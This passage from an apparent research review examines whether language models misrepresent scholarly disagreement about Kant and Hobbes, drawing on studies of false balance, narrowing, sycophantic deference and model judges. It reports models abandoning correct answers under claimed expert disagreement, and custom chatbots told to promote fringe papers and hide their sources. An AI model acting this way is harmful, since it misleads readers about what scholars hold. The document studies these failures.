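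A judge can rank models correctly and still score many answers wrongly. In LALA, people and the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the models almost identically, but a fifth of their scores, compared question by question, differed by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the answers, because the people and the judge scored separate sets.

LALA's second judge, Qwen3 14B, made a clearer error. One question describes a man in a bright shirt who recites a gardener's telephone number from memory. A friend asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. One model answered that he had bought a record and given his friend the track number of a song about a gardener, though the question mentions no record or song. Qwen gave this answer full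 marks for explaining a double meaning. A judge that makes this mistake would also give credit for an invented reading of Hobbes if it sounded like an interpretation.

Judges may also favour their own answers. For ProHist-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 marked several models, including a version of itself. In LALA, Sol ranked itself second, whereas people had ranked it third. Foster and colleagues say that differences between the two sets of answers could explain that result. Wu and Bodhwani advise researchers to check judges against people, especially on perspectives the judge is unlikely to know. Minority readings of Kant are an example.

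### The missing study

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores models' lists of readings of Kant or Hobbes against the scholarship. OvertonBench, DebateQA and PluralEval measure how many views an answer covers, but none takes those views from scholarship. ProHist-Bench and LALA rely on scholars but mostly mark answers on whether they are correct or complete. Wu and Bodhwani found only four papers that met their criteria and dealt with covering a range of views, and they classed all four as using the views of a general population. Their survey was about AI alignment, so it could easily have missed a small study by theologians or literary critics.

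A useful first study could cover just five narrow questions, such as whether Kant forbade every lie, whether he believed in one world or two, why Hobbes's subjects must obey, how far they must obey, and what kind of person his state is. Two specialists, working separately, would each compile a reference list for every question. They would then agree on a final version and publish it before seeing any answers from models.

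The researchers would then ask three current models each question ten times, because a model can give different readings each time. They would use separate conversations without retrieval and record each model's exact version and the date. This would produce 150 answers and, at about four readings each, about 600 readings to check. Two specialists who didn't know which model wrote which answer would match the readings to the list, and a third would settle disagreements. At ten minutes an answer, each of the first two would need about 25 hours to mark everything.

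If 75 per cent of a model's 200 readings were valid, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. The real margin would be wider, because a model that makes a mistake once will probably repeat it. Even so, 200 readings would be enough to tell whether invented readings are rare or common, but not to separate two models with similar scores.

The study would also need a human comparison, since nobody knows whether a coverage of 0.60 is poor. Gao and colleagues gave their questions to about 20 history professors and doctoral students, some of whom had to answer without books. Doctoral students in philosophy could likewise write lists from memory, and the specialists could mark them alongside the models' answers. To help catch strawmen, the researchers could also use OvertonBench's rating question to ask living defenders of each reading how well the answer represents them.

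Kant and Hobbes are probably easy cases, because so many people have written about them. Adding one question about a much less studied philosopher would begin to show how much the results depend on fame.

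## Do models invent disagreement or give it false balance?

No one has run such a study, so the evidence on whether models exaggerate disagreement has to come from other subjects, mainly politics, science and modern history. A model can exaggerate disagreement by inventing a reading or by presenting a real minority reading as if it had as much support as the majority one.

Hobbes scholars agree that his laws of nature require people to submit to government. Suppose a student tells a model she doubts this and asks for "the three main interpretations" of the question. If the model describes three camps, it has invented a dispute. This might happen because post-training may reward answers that avoid taking sides, because her question assumes that three interpretations exist, or because the model adjusts its answer to fit her doubt. She can reword her question or leave out her doubt, but she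 can't change how the developer trained the model.

### Does post-training make models too neutral?

For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 philosophers at 14 American universities. Some had hardly used a model before and tried GPT-4 during the interview. The philosophers called models "bland" and "cowardly", and complained that they tried to see all sides without reaching a judgement. But they were assessing models as partners in philosophical work, and a model that is dull to work with can still describe a dispute accurately. Several also found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself, which is closer to deference than to neutrality. Models have changed so much since then that these interviews are now mainly of historical interest.

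Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, measured neutrality directly. They collected about 900 questions from ten datasets, each with two defensible answers. The questions covered moral dilemmas, disputed causes, ambiguous language, unsolved problems ("Are there parallel universes?"), matters of taste, public controversies and social norms. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions on which the more popular answer had at most 70 per cent support. They then gave each model three roles:

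- **Answer writer.** The model says whether it agrees, disagrees or finds the matter debatable.
- **Judge.** The model reads a short argument for each side. In one version it picks the better argument or declares a tie, and in the other it scores each argument from 0 to 10, with equal scores counting as neutral.
- **Debater.** Two copies of the model argue opposite sides over three rounds, and a third copy picks a winner or declares a tie.

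The models were Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. They were generally most neutral when writing answers, especially on public controversies, matters of taste and unsolved problems. All of them were much less neutral when comparing two arguments side by side. For example, they favoured watching sport on television because it is convenient. Scoring the arguments separately made them less neutral on controversies but more neutral on ambiguous language. Debates reduced neutrality in nearly every case. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that training models to give balanced answers may have produced only a "facade of neutrality".

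The answer writers' neutrality came partly from how the researchers asked. In a pilot with GPT-4o, they left out the "debatable" option, and the model often picked a side. They then included a neutral option in every role to give the models the best chance of being neutral. Someone who asks what Kant thought about lying offers no such option, so the high scores may not carry over to questions like that.

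The study also doesn't show whether model judges prefer balanced answers to one-sided ones, because every argument they judged took a side. This limits what the results can tell us about post-training, where developers often use model judges to decide which answers to reward. If judges favored balanced answers, the models trained on their decisions would learn to write them.

None of the questions asked what a philosopher's text means, and some, such as "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?", may not belong in the set. Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether such questions lack a consensus. A model that called this one debatable would score as neutral, although many scholars would call that answer false balance.

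In newer tests, models took sides more often than they stayed neutral. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked models for a yes or no and a brief explanation. Between 0 and 11 per cent of answers were balanced, and the rate was usually zero. The main exceptions were LGBT rights and abortion, on which models sometimes avoided a direct answer despite the instructions. That looks more like caution about particular political topics than a general habit of neutrality. If so, questions about Kant may not prompt the same caution.

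Models' answers can also leave out real disputes about history. *Same question, different history* (2026) describes models that give one confident answer to contested questions about who invented a technology. That answer can change with the language of the question. A student who asks in Portuguese may learn about the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont while one who asks in English may not, and neither would learn about the dispute.

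None of these studies compared a model's answers to the same questions before and after post-training, which would directly test the effect of post-training. It remains a plausible cause of exaggerated disagreement, but the evidence is indirect.

### Questions that assume a dispute

There is better evidence that models go along with what a question assumes. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims, with five levels of wording that increasingly took the claim for granted. The table gives the percentage of accurate answers at the lowest and highest levels. "Reasoning" means the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

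| Model | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, no reasoning | 72.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 78.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B, no reasoning | 74.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B, reasoning | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B, no reasoning | 73.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning | 78.9 | 52.9 |

Reasoning helped, but accuracy still fell by at least 24 points. These are fairly small models, and the largest current ones may do better.

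A specialist's question can contain an assumption that is harder to spot. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write up a supposed discovery for a physics journal. The discovery involved a neutron star with ten times the mass of the Sun, about four times the possible maximum. Only one or two of the models noticed that this mass was impossible. None noticed that the detector described could not have found the neutron star's partner, a black hole of 1,000 solar masses.

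A request for "the three main interpretations" assumes that a dispute exists and that it has three main positions. On Kant and lying, where the draft reference list has seven readings, a model that accepts the request has to omit some or merge them. On whether Hobbes's laws of nature require submission to government, it has to invent positions or reword one position several times. Such assumptions may be even harder to catch than false facts, because a model's training text may well contradict a false fact, but scholars seldom write that nobody holds a third view.

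Researchers could test this by asking a model whether scholars disagree about a point, then asking separately for the two, three and five main interpretations of it. If the model lists as many interpretations as requested each time, the wording of the question is at least partly responsible for the number. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a scoring rule that would suit this test. A judge receives the question's false assumption and the correct information, then scores a reply 1 if it challenges the assumption and 0 if it accepts it.

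### Do models defer to users and experts?

A user's doubts do not always push a model towards false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The simulated users were neutral, concerned or sceptical. Cheon counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged or presented two sides. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama's rate of consensus phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185. Qwen's rose less, Mistral's hardly changed, and none of the three shifted towards false balance.

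Llama was sometimes an exception. It rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. When the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, it stated facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. False balance may also be easier to avoid on settled science, because the consensus probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data.

Models changed their answers more easily when another source contradicted them. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and contract law, with evidence for each. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, sometimes describing that assistant as a specialist. The assistant gave no reasons. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9 per cent of its correct answers when a specialist disagreed, and 10.0 per cent when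 the source was anonymous. Disagreement from a specialist lowered all five models' accuracy, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points.

All five were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but that was not enough. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it changes. Then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

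Accuracy rises only if *b* ÷ *h* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). For a model that starts out 90 per cent right, the threshold is nine. In a smaller test where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini started out 91.8 per cent right. It changed 70.0 per cent of its wrong answers and 27.7 per cent of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

Models did not always change their answers more often when the source was called a specialist. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers less often for a specialist than for an anonymous source. Results also varied among the newer models that Tang and Lin tested on 250 questions. Disagreement from a specialist lowered GPT-5.6-terra's score by 8.8 points and Grok 4.5's by 4.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed any answers.

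The specialist in Tang and Lin's study was another AI assistant, so their results may not predict how a model responds to a student with an opinion. The subtitle of *Authority Bias in Language Models* calls deferring to a source and agreeing with a user "not interchangeable".

Asking directly for a revisionist account had the largest effect on what models wrote. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, mostly from the twentieth century. They paired a factual account of each with a revisionist one, such as the Soviet claim that reports of radiation after the 1957 Kyshtym explosion were rumours. Five mid-sized models wrote about every event in 11 formats, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts. Under neutral prompts, between 10.6 per cent (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6 per cent (Mistral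 7B) of the answers failed to match the factual account. When the prompt asked for the revisionist version, between 80.7 and 96.9 per cent failed to match it.

Ortu and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. For most models, the most common failure was leaving out or softening the worst facts. False balance made up 44.7 per cent of Grok-3-mini's failures and 28.5 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's, or roughly 5 and 3 per cent of all their answers under neutral prompts. Those figures may be too high, because one of the formats was a set of debate arguments, and the scoring counted neutral compliance with a request for opposing views as false balance. Some of the counted failures were therefore models doing what the user asked.

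The same caution applies to the revisionist requests, because a person who asks for a post defending a country against accusations presumably expects it to be one-sided, unlike someone who asks what happened. The researchers also worked without professional historians, and language models did most of the scoring.

The experiments on scepticism, expert disagreement and revisionism all concern facts, so a model that abandons a correct answer has made a mistake. Interpretation is less clear-cut, because a student who favours Allais's reading of Kant's things in themselves has made no mistake, and a model that responds by saying more about Allais may be helping her. But the set of rival readings and the support for each should not depend on her preference. PluralEval found that models cover fewer opinions after a user reveals a belief, which suggests that a user's preference sometimes does affect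 them. Comparing a model's lists of scholarly readings with and without a stated preference would show whether this happens there too.

### When fringe claims have real defenders

Collins and colleagues also showed how easily someone can make a model present fringe claims as established science, which they call "malignment". Without retraining the model, they built two custom versions of ChatGPT on GPT-5.1, one for gravitational waves and one for the fine structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, an online archive of alternative views. They told both versions to treat these papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that led back to viXra.

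Two physicists on the team chose the papers, wrote 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the custom versions scored between 0 and 2.

One question was whether a deeper law of physics can explain the fine structure constant. The physicists answered that nobody knows yet. The custom version answered yes and described this as the consistent view "across the literature", though that literature was only the ten uploaded papers. It then listed ten explanations and named an author for each.

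Each of those explanations has a real defender, so none was invented. The answer misleads because it omits how little support they have among physicists. Ordinary ChatGPT mentioned similar ideas when asked for a formula for the constant, but described them as speculative and unsupported by physical theory. So a model can include a fringe view without giving it false balance.

Fringe claims gained standing only in the versions that the team had configured to promote them, so the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary models exaggerate fringe views. It also did not separate the effect of the papers from that of the instructions. Still, a lecturer who built a course chatbot on ten articles from one school of Hobbes interpretation, and told it to rely on them, might unintentionally produce a similar distortion.

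### What do readers conclude from two sides?

Terzian's account of false balance predicts that readers will take a report of two sides as evidence that experts are split. The psychologists Imundo and Rapp (2021) had already tested something close to this in three experiments on climate change. They showed people contrarian views, either alone or with the consensus view. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when the consensus view appeared beside them, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference.

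Readers who do not discount a contrarian without expertise may not discount a listed interpretation whose only defender is obscure, even if the model names that person.

According to SESP Magazine's *‘Both’ Sides Now* (2022), people gave climate deniers less weight after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus. A model could add a similar sentence to a list of interpretations. But many of the participants already had opinions about climate science. Few people have opinions about Kant's things in themselves, so a two-sided answer on that topic could influence readers more. Readers might also care less about how many scholars agree. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility.

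### When is a balanced list right?

A defender of balanced answers can reply that philosophers really do disagree about many questions, so a model that lists two sides is usually accurate. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) offers some support for this by tracing false balance to journalists who take a rule suited to opinions and interpretations and apply it to facts, which have an objectively correct answer. If so, one might think a list of interpretations can never be falsely balanced.

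But the number of scholars who defend an interpretation is a matter of fact. Someone who doubts that any reading of Hobbes is objectively correct can still be wrong to say that scholars are evenly divided about one. Adding "most scholars agree" to every answer wouldn't solve the problem either. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also treats an unsupported claim of consensus as slant. In Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, Rapp advises conveying expert consensus "if it exists".

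A single balanced answer can't show whether a model is following the scholarship or balancing everything. To find out, a checker has to compare the model's answers on questions where scholars are divided with its answers where they mostly agree. The Kant and Hobbes material already includes suitable questions:

| Question | State of the scholarship | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does Kant describe one world or two? | Philosophers surveyed who chose a side split about 57 to 43 | Both readings, with similar standing |
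| Did Hobbes base his moral theory on the claim that people always act for their own benefit? | This was once the dominant reading, but scholars now widely reject it | The older reading, described as one that has lost most of its support |
| Do Hobbes's laws of nature require people to submit to government? | Scholars agree that they do | One answer, with no dispute |

A model that says "scholars are divided" in all three cases is right about Kant only by luck. If its answers change with the state of the scholarship, its balanced answer on Kant probably reflects a real dispute. Testing this properly would take many more questions, worded alike and about equally famous topics, so that neither wording nor fame could explain differences in the answers.

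The comparison works only where somebody knows how much support each reading has. On Kant and lying, a model can at most name each reading's defenders and state that the readings' relative support is unknown.

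## Do models reduce real disagreement to the majority view?

A model can also make the opposite mistake and give only the most common reading of a question on which scholars disagree. This is easy to notice when the answer gives one reading, but harder when it presents three versions of the same reading as if they were different.

Most of the evidence comes from tests that asked models for one answer at a time, where the most common answer is a reasonable one to expect. Someone who asks for a list wants the other answers too.

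### Why answers might narrow

Textbooks, lecture notes and student essays repeat the standard account of a philosopher, while a specialist's rival account may appear in only one book and a few reviews. Suppose a model's training leads it to assign probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 per cent to three readings of Kant (these figures are invented). If the model chose in those proportions, it would give the third reading about once in 20 answers.

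Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, makes the likely options even likelier. If the model chose whole readings rather than words, a temperature of 0.5 would square each probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. The first reading's share would rise from 70 to 88 per cent (0.70² ÷ (0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05²)), and the third's would fall from 5 per cent to about one in 220 answers. At temperature 0, the model would give the first reading every time.

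Post-training can narrow answers further. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared models from eight open families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, before and after post-training. The researchers asked each model 64 versions of a question about solving climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the keywords in the answers into 48 topics. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often and mentioned nuclear power, political change and alternative economic systems less often.

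Large post-trained models had about 45 times higher odds of mentioning renewable energy than small models without post-training. Peter and colleagues describe the topic as almost 50 times "more likely" to appear, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. A 45-fold increase in odds would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 83 per cent.

They found a similar pattern on poverty and homelessness, where universal basic income became more common and landlord and pension reform became less common. Newer commercial models mostly showed the same pattern on climate, but they mentioned nuclear power more often, so post-training doesn't always make the same topics less common.

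A typical question in the study asked for the "best" concrete approach "in a sentence". One sentence leaves little room for alternatives, and the word "concrete" favours answers like building wind farms over answers like changing the economic system. Better instruction-following may partly explain the post-trained models' answers.

A model without post-training is also a doubtful standard for how varied answers should be. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) compared people's continuations of stories with those of a model at successive stages of post-training. Before post-training, the model's style varied across stories about six times as much as the human writers' did. That ratio fell to 0.85 after the first stage and to about half by the last. Post-training removed the excess variety first, then some of the variety found in human writing. Someone who compared the final model only with the model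 before post-training would count both as losses.

Neither study tested how models interpret a philosopher. But both compared models before and after post-training, which the studies of false balance did not do. The evidence that post-training narrows answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them too balanced.

### One view in several wordings

The following answer to "Why must Hobbes's subjects obey?" is constructed and is not a model's output:

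Rational-choice interpreters argue that subjects obey because it serves their interests. Security-based interpreters argue that they obey because the sovereign protects them from violent death. Realist interpreters argue that they obey because the alternative is war.

All three sentences describe the self-interest reading that Gauthier and Hampton defended. Someone who accepts the first has no reason to reject the others, since safety and peace are the interests that reading refers to. The answer leaves out the readings of Warrender, Martinich and Lloyd. A checker who looked at each sentence separately would count all three as valid readings. After merging them, the checker would find only one of the four readings on the reference list, a coverage of 0.25.

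If a user asks for three readings and one of them dominated the model's training text, the model could easily give that reading three times in different words. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found many cases of models repeating an idea this way. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how close the responses were in meaning. Even at temperature 1.0, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

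Those scores look high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that responses to unrelated requests received. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that this baseline was too low. They found that two responses to the same request score about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

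Neither team had a usable set of human responses for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so constantly may be reproducing a human habit.

Similarity scores would be a poor way to detect when two readings are the same view in different words. Allison and Van Cleve disagree about Kant, but summaries of their books would share words such as "appearance", "object" and "thing in itself", so software could score them as nearly identical. Whoever checks the readings still has to ask whether someone could accept one and reject the other.

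Schaeffer and colleagues also found that models could produce less common ideas but rarely chose one when giving a single answer. They collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models. In 617 responses the model committed to one metaphor, and 85 per cent of those used the river. In another 132, the model offered several. Of the 37 comparisons that appeared anywhere in the collection, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several. Asking for several readings of Kant may likewise bring out some that a short answer would omit, although a rare reading, unlike a rare metaphor, needs a scholar to defend it.

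### Simulated philosophers

The most direct evidence about philosophers comes from *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026), a study in which language models imitated individual philosophers. Shi and Haupt collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to the 100 questions in the PhilPapers survey. For each philosopher, they told a model to answer as a professional philosopher with the same university, doctorate, specialisms and interests. They tested six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that model that they had trained further.

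They scored each answer from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with "lean against", "agnostic" and "lean toward" spaced evenly between. They then calculated each question's variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean.

| Source of answers | Average variance per question | Answers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 63.8% |
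| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 30.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further | 0.028 | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 50.9% |

A variance of 0.062 means a typical distance from the mean of about 0.25, or one step on the scale. For GPT-5.1, the distance is about 0.16. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher it answered for.

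The models also made specialists in a field too alike. In the full PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. GPT-5.1 almost always paired a specialism in the philosophy of biology with a "biological" view of personal identity (a correlation of 0.93), although the survey found no significant link. The shared word may explain this pairing, since Shi and Haupt suspect that models rely on such verbal associations.

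Some of the stereotypes were accurate. For example, most specialists in the philosophy of religion accept theism, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that. Across all pairings of background and view, the average correlation was no higher for the models than for the humans, so the exaggeration was concentrated in a few pairings. The sample of 277 also included fewer than five specialists for each link that Shi and Haupt thought the models had made up.

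A model that reduced Kant scholarship to the majority view might write "Kantians argue that..." and attribute one view of lying to all Kant scholars. Wood, Korsgaard and Timmermann all specialize in Kant, but they disagree about what he thought.

Shi and Haupt hoped that training on real answers would help. They used 3,434 examples, each pairing a philosopher's actual answer with its opposite, to train their copy of Llama to prefer the actual one. The copy got better at reproducing how strongly philosophers' answers to different questions are correlated. But its answers to each question became more uniform, and on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

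They suggest that there were too few examples, or that the method teaches a model to find one correct answer. Their software may also have discarded some of the missing variety, because it rejected "combination of views" as an invalid answer. The trained copy gave that answer 2,312 times, up from 686 before training.

### How much of the collapse comes from the test?

Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0 to exclude random variation, but this also removes some real disagreement. If 60 of 100 philosophers with identical profiles accept a view and 40 reject it, the variance of their answers is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would still answer "accept" for all 100, because that is the most likely answer for each of them, so its variance would be 0. A low variance therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks information about the disagreement. Shi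 and Haupt leave other temperatures to future work.

Missing answers may also have inflated the human variance. The human data lacked 80.9 per cent of the possible answers, which left an average of about 53 per question. Shi and Haupt think it plausible that philosophers skip questions they haven't considered deeply, whatever their position. But these philosophers may also be undecided, in which case their answers would have fallen near the middle of the scale and lowered the variance. Many of the models' answers were missing too, so the two sets cover different combinations of philosopher and question. Comparing only the combinations that both sets include would be fairer.

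The result is also hard to apply to lists of interpretations because the models were predicting philosophers' own views. Most of the questions were about topics such as theism or free will. Shi and Haupt classed only four as history of philosophy, and the models' predictions for those ranked tenth in accuracy out of 14 fields. Even for those four, the prompt supplied the possible answers. A model that predicts "one world" for every philosopher could still name both readings of Kant if asked to list them.

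### Do models agree because they are right?

Economics has a larger record of expert opinion than philosophy does. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, used 45,983 responses that leading economists gave to 885 statements about economics between 2011 and 2026. They asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate the same statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

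On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4 per cent of the time, while two economists did so 39.1 per cent of the time. Among the one-third of statements that economists disagreed about most, the figures were 61.0 and 31.2 per cent. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company.

The models used fewer of the available answers, which made them more likely to agree by chance. They almost never chose "strongly agree", which the economists chose 13.1 per cent of the time. Most of the gap remains after a rough correction for chance based on the overall share of each answer, which gives a kappa of about 0.46 for the models and 0.16 for the economists. Each model also answered as an unnamed "expert academic economist", while the economists answered as themselves. Fifteen attempts to give a typical expert's answer should agree more often than different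 people's own opinions.

On average, two models gave the same answer on 69.4 per cent of statements, but a model matched the economists' most common answer on only 57.8 per cent. Two models can't both give that answer more often than either one does, so an average pair must have agreed on some other answer at least 11.6 per cent of the time. Sometimes this may mean only that both models chose "agree" where most economists chose "strongly agree". Still, the models share tendencies that accuracy about the profession's majority view doesn't explain.

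One such tendency may be a preference for famous people. Thirteen of the 15 models agreed significantly more often with Nobel laureates than with other economists, by up to 3 percentage points. Gürdal and Torul suggest that training text gives extra weight to prominent economists, but the same result would appear if laureates held the majority view more often. A similar effect in philosophy would favour well-known interpreters such as Allison, though a difference of 3 points would be too small to hide a rival reading. All 15 models were less likely to match economists who reported high confidence, apparently because those economists often held minority views.

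Celli and Spathulas (2025), in *Language Models reach higher Agreement than Humans in Historical Interpretation*, found that models agreed with one another more than people did when annotating short historical texts. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic subjects, the annotations applied two theories about repeating cycles in history, and the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The review takes the higher agreement as a sign that models could reduce subjective bias.

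Celli and Spathulas found that people tended to disagree because of personal biases, while models disagreed when they skipped information or made things up. But they also found cultural bias in both groups, and annotators who share a bias will agree with each other. The task was also narrower than interpreting Hobbes, because the annotators were given a theory and didn't have to decide which theory was right.

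Agreement between models can be good evidence when there is something definite to find. In Wang and colleagues' study of quotations from Confucius, the experts accepted 88.5 per cent of the borrowings that two or more models had proposed, compared with about two-thirds of the rest. But keeping only the shared proposals would have excluded many genuine borrowings. If several models list the same reading of Kant, that is some evidence that the reading exists, but it is little help in judging whether they have missed others.

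Models can also agree more with each other without agreeing more with readers. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), readers and models picked sentences from the same documents. In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model picked 14. Two readers had 4.1 of their choices in common, and two models had 8.7. More capable models agreed with readers more often, but only up to the level at which readers agreed with each other. Agreement between models kept rising beyond that level, so a better match with readers cannot explain all of the increase. A student who gets the same reading of Hobbes from three models should not treat them as three independent opinions.

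### Can an accurate summary still influence readers?

Every sentence in a summary can be accurate even if the summary contains only the majority reading. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested whether accurate summaries can affect what readers think. They had 1,912 people in the United States read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. Everyone then gave opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

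On a scale where 5 is the most liberal, readers' opinions averaged 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones. The average was 3.67 when GPT-4o's summaries were given a liberal framing and 3.36 when they were given a conservative one. All the summaries were factually accurate, so the differences came from how they presented the events.

The effect of the ordinary summaries was small, and it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Wikipedia's summaries have their own emphasis, so we can't tell from the comparison which source was more slanted. Shu and colleagues measured political opinions rather than beliefs about scholarship. A student who reads only the one-world account of Kant may conclude that scholars agree on it, but that would need a separate test.

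### Should a short answer give only the best-supported reading?

Someone who asks a quick question about Kant usually wants an answer, not a survey of the literature. On this view, a model that gives the best-supported reading is doing its job, and one that gives it every time is reliable. Peter and colleagues partly agree, noting that a narrower range of answers is not a problem in itself, because post-training should also make answers more accurate and relevant.

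It is reasonable to put the best-supported reading first. The mistake is to present it as simply what Kant meant. A constructed answer shows how little space the alternative takes:

Kant probably meant one set of things considered in two ways. More philosophers favour this reading than any other, but about a third think he meant two sets of things.

When nobody has measured how many scholars support each reading, as with Kant on lying, a model that presents the most familiar reading first may do so because that reading appears often in textbooks. The model could instead start with a reading it can support from the text and mention that some scholars disagree.

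A checker can test whether a model omits rival readings only for brevity by asking the same question in two new conversations, requesting a short answer in one and a list of the competing readings in the other. If the short answer gives only Allison's reading of Kant, the model was just being brief if its list also includes Van Cleve's and Allais's readings, but it has reduced the dispute to one side if the list only repeats Allison's reading in three different wordings.

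## Do models state each reading fairly and credit the right scholar?

A model's list could include Allison, Van Cleve and Allais and still misstate what they argued. It might drop a qualification, weaken an argument, credit a real position to the wrong scholar, or cite a work that does not exist. A checker should count these errors separately, because a model that almost never makes one of them may make another very often.

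Korsgaard's argument about lying to a murderer can illustrate all four. These sentences are constructed and are not a model's output:

- "Korsgaard argues that Kant's universal law formula permits lying to a murderer." This drops a qualification. She claims it only for a murderer who hides his purpose and thinks nobody has recognised him.
- "She argues that the lie passes Kant's test because everyone could follow the rule 'lie when you are addressing a murderer'." This weakens her argument. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* points out that she needs a different rule, "lie when you believe you are addressing a murderer".
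- "She argues that Kant's 1797 essay belongs to the philosophy of law and not to ethics." This credits a real position to the wrong scholar. Timmermann describes the essay that way, but Korsgaard's argument is mainly about the *Groundwork*.
- "She develops the argument in 'Kant's Two Answers to the Murderer' (1988)." There is no such article. The argument comes from Korsgaard's "The Right to Lie: Kant on Dealing with Evil", which appeared in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* in 1986.

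The weakened argument is probably the hardest to catch, because the two rules differ by only two words. If everyone lied when addressing a murderer, murderers would expect lies and the argument would fail. Korsgaard's rule avoids this because her murderer thinks his secret is safe. A reader who saw only the constructed sentence would think she had made an elementary mistake.

Dropping the qualification also makes her critics harder to follow. A blog post, *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010), objects that her approach helps with only some versions of the case, but readers who haven't heard of the qualification can't make sense of that objection. Including it takes few words. *Lying, Deception and Kant* fits it into a one-sentence summary of her theory by mentioning that the murderer "makes a secret of her murderousness".

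### Would the defender accept the summary?

A simple test of fairness is whether the person who defends a reading would accept the summary of it. Korsgaard could reject the first constructed sentence by pointing to the missing condition. If the scholar has died, as Paton has, the checker could ask someone else who defends the same reading.

This test is stricter than some definitions of a straw man. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of how researchers in language technology write, annotators had to call a position a straw man if no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend it. Under that definition, the constructed sentence "Korsgaard thinks people may lie whenever it saves a life" would not be a straw man, because many competent philosophers hold that view. But Korsgaard could object that she doesn't hold it.

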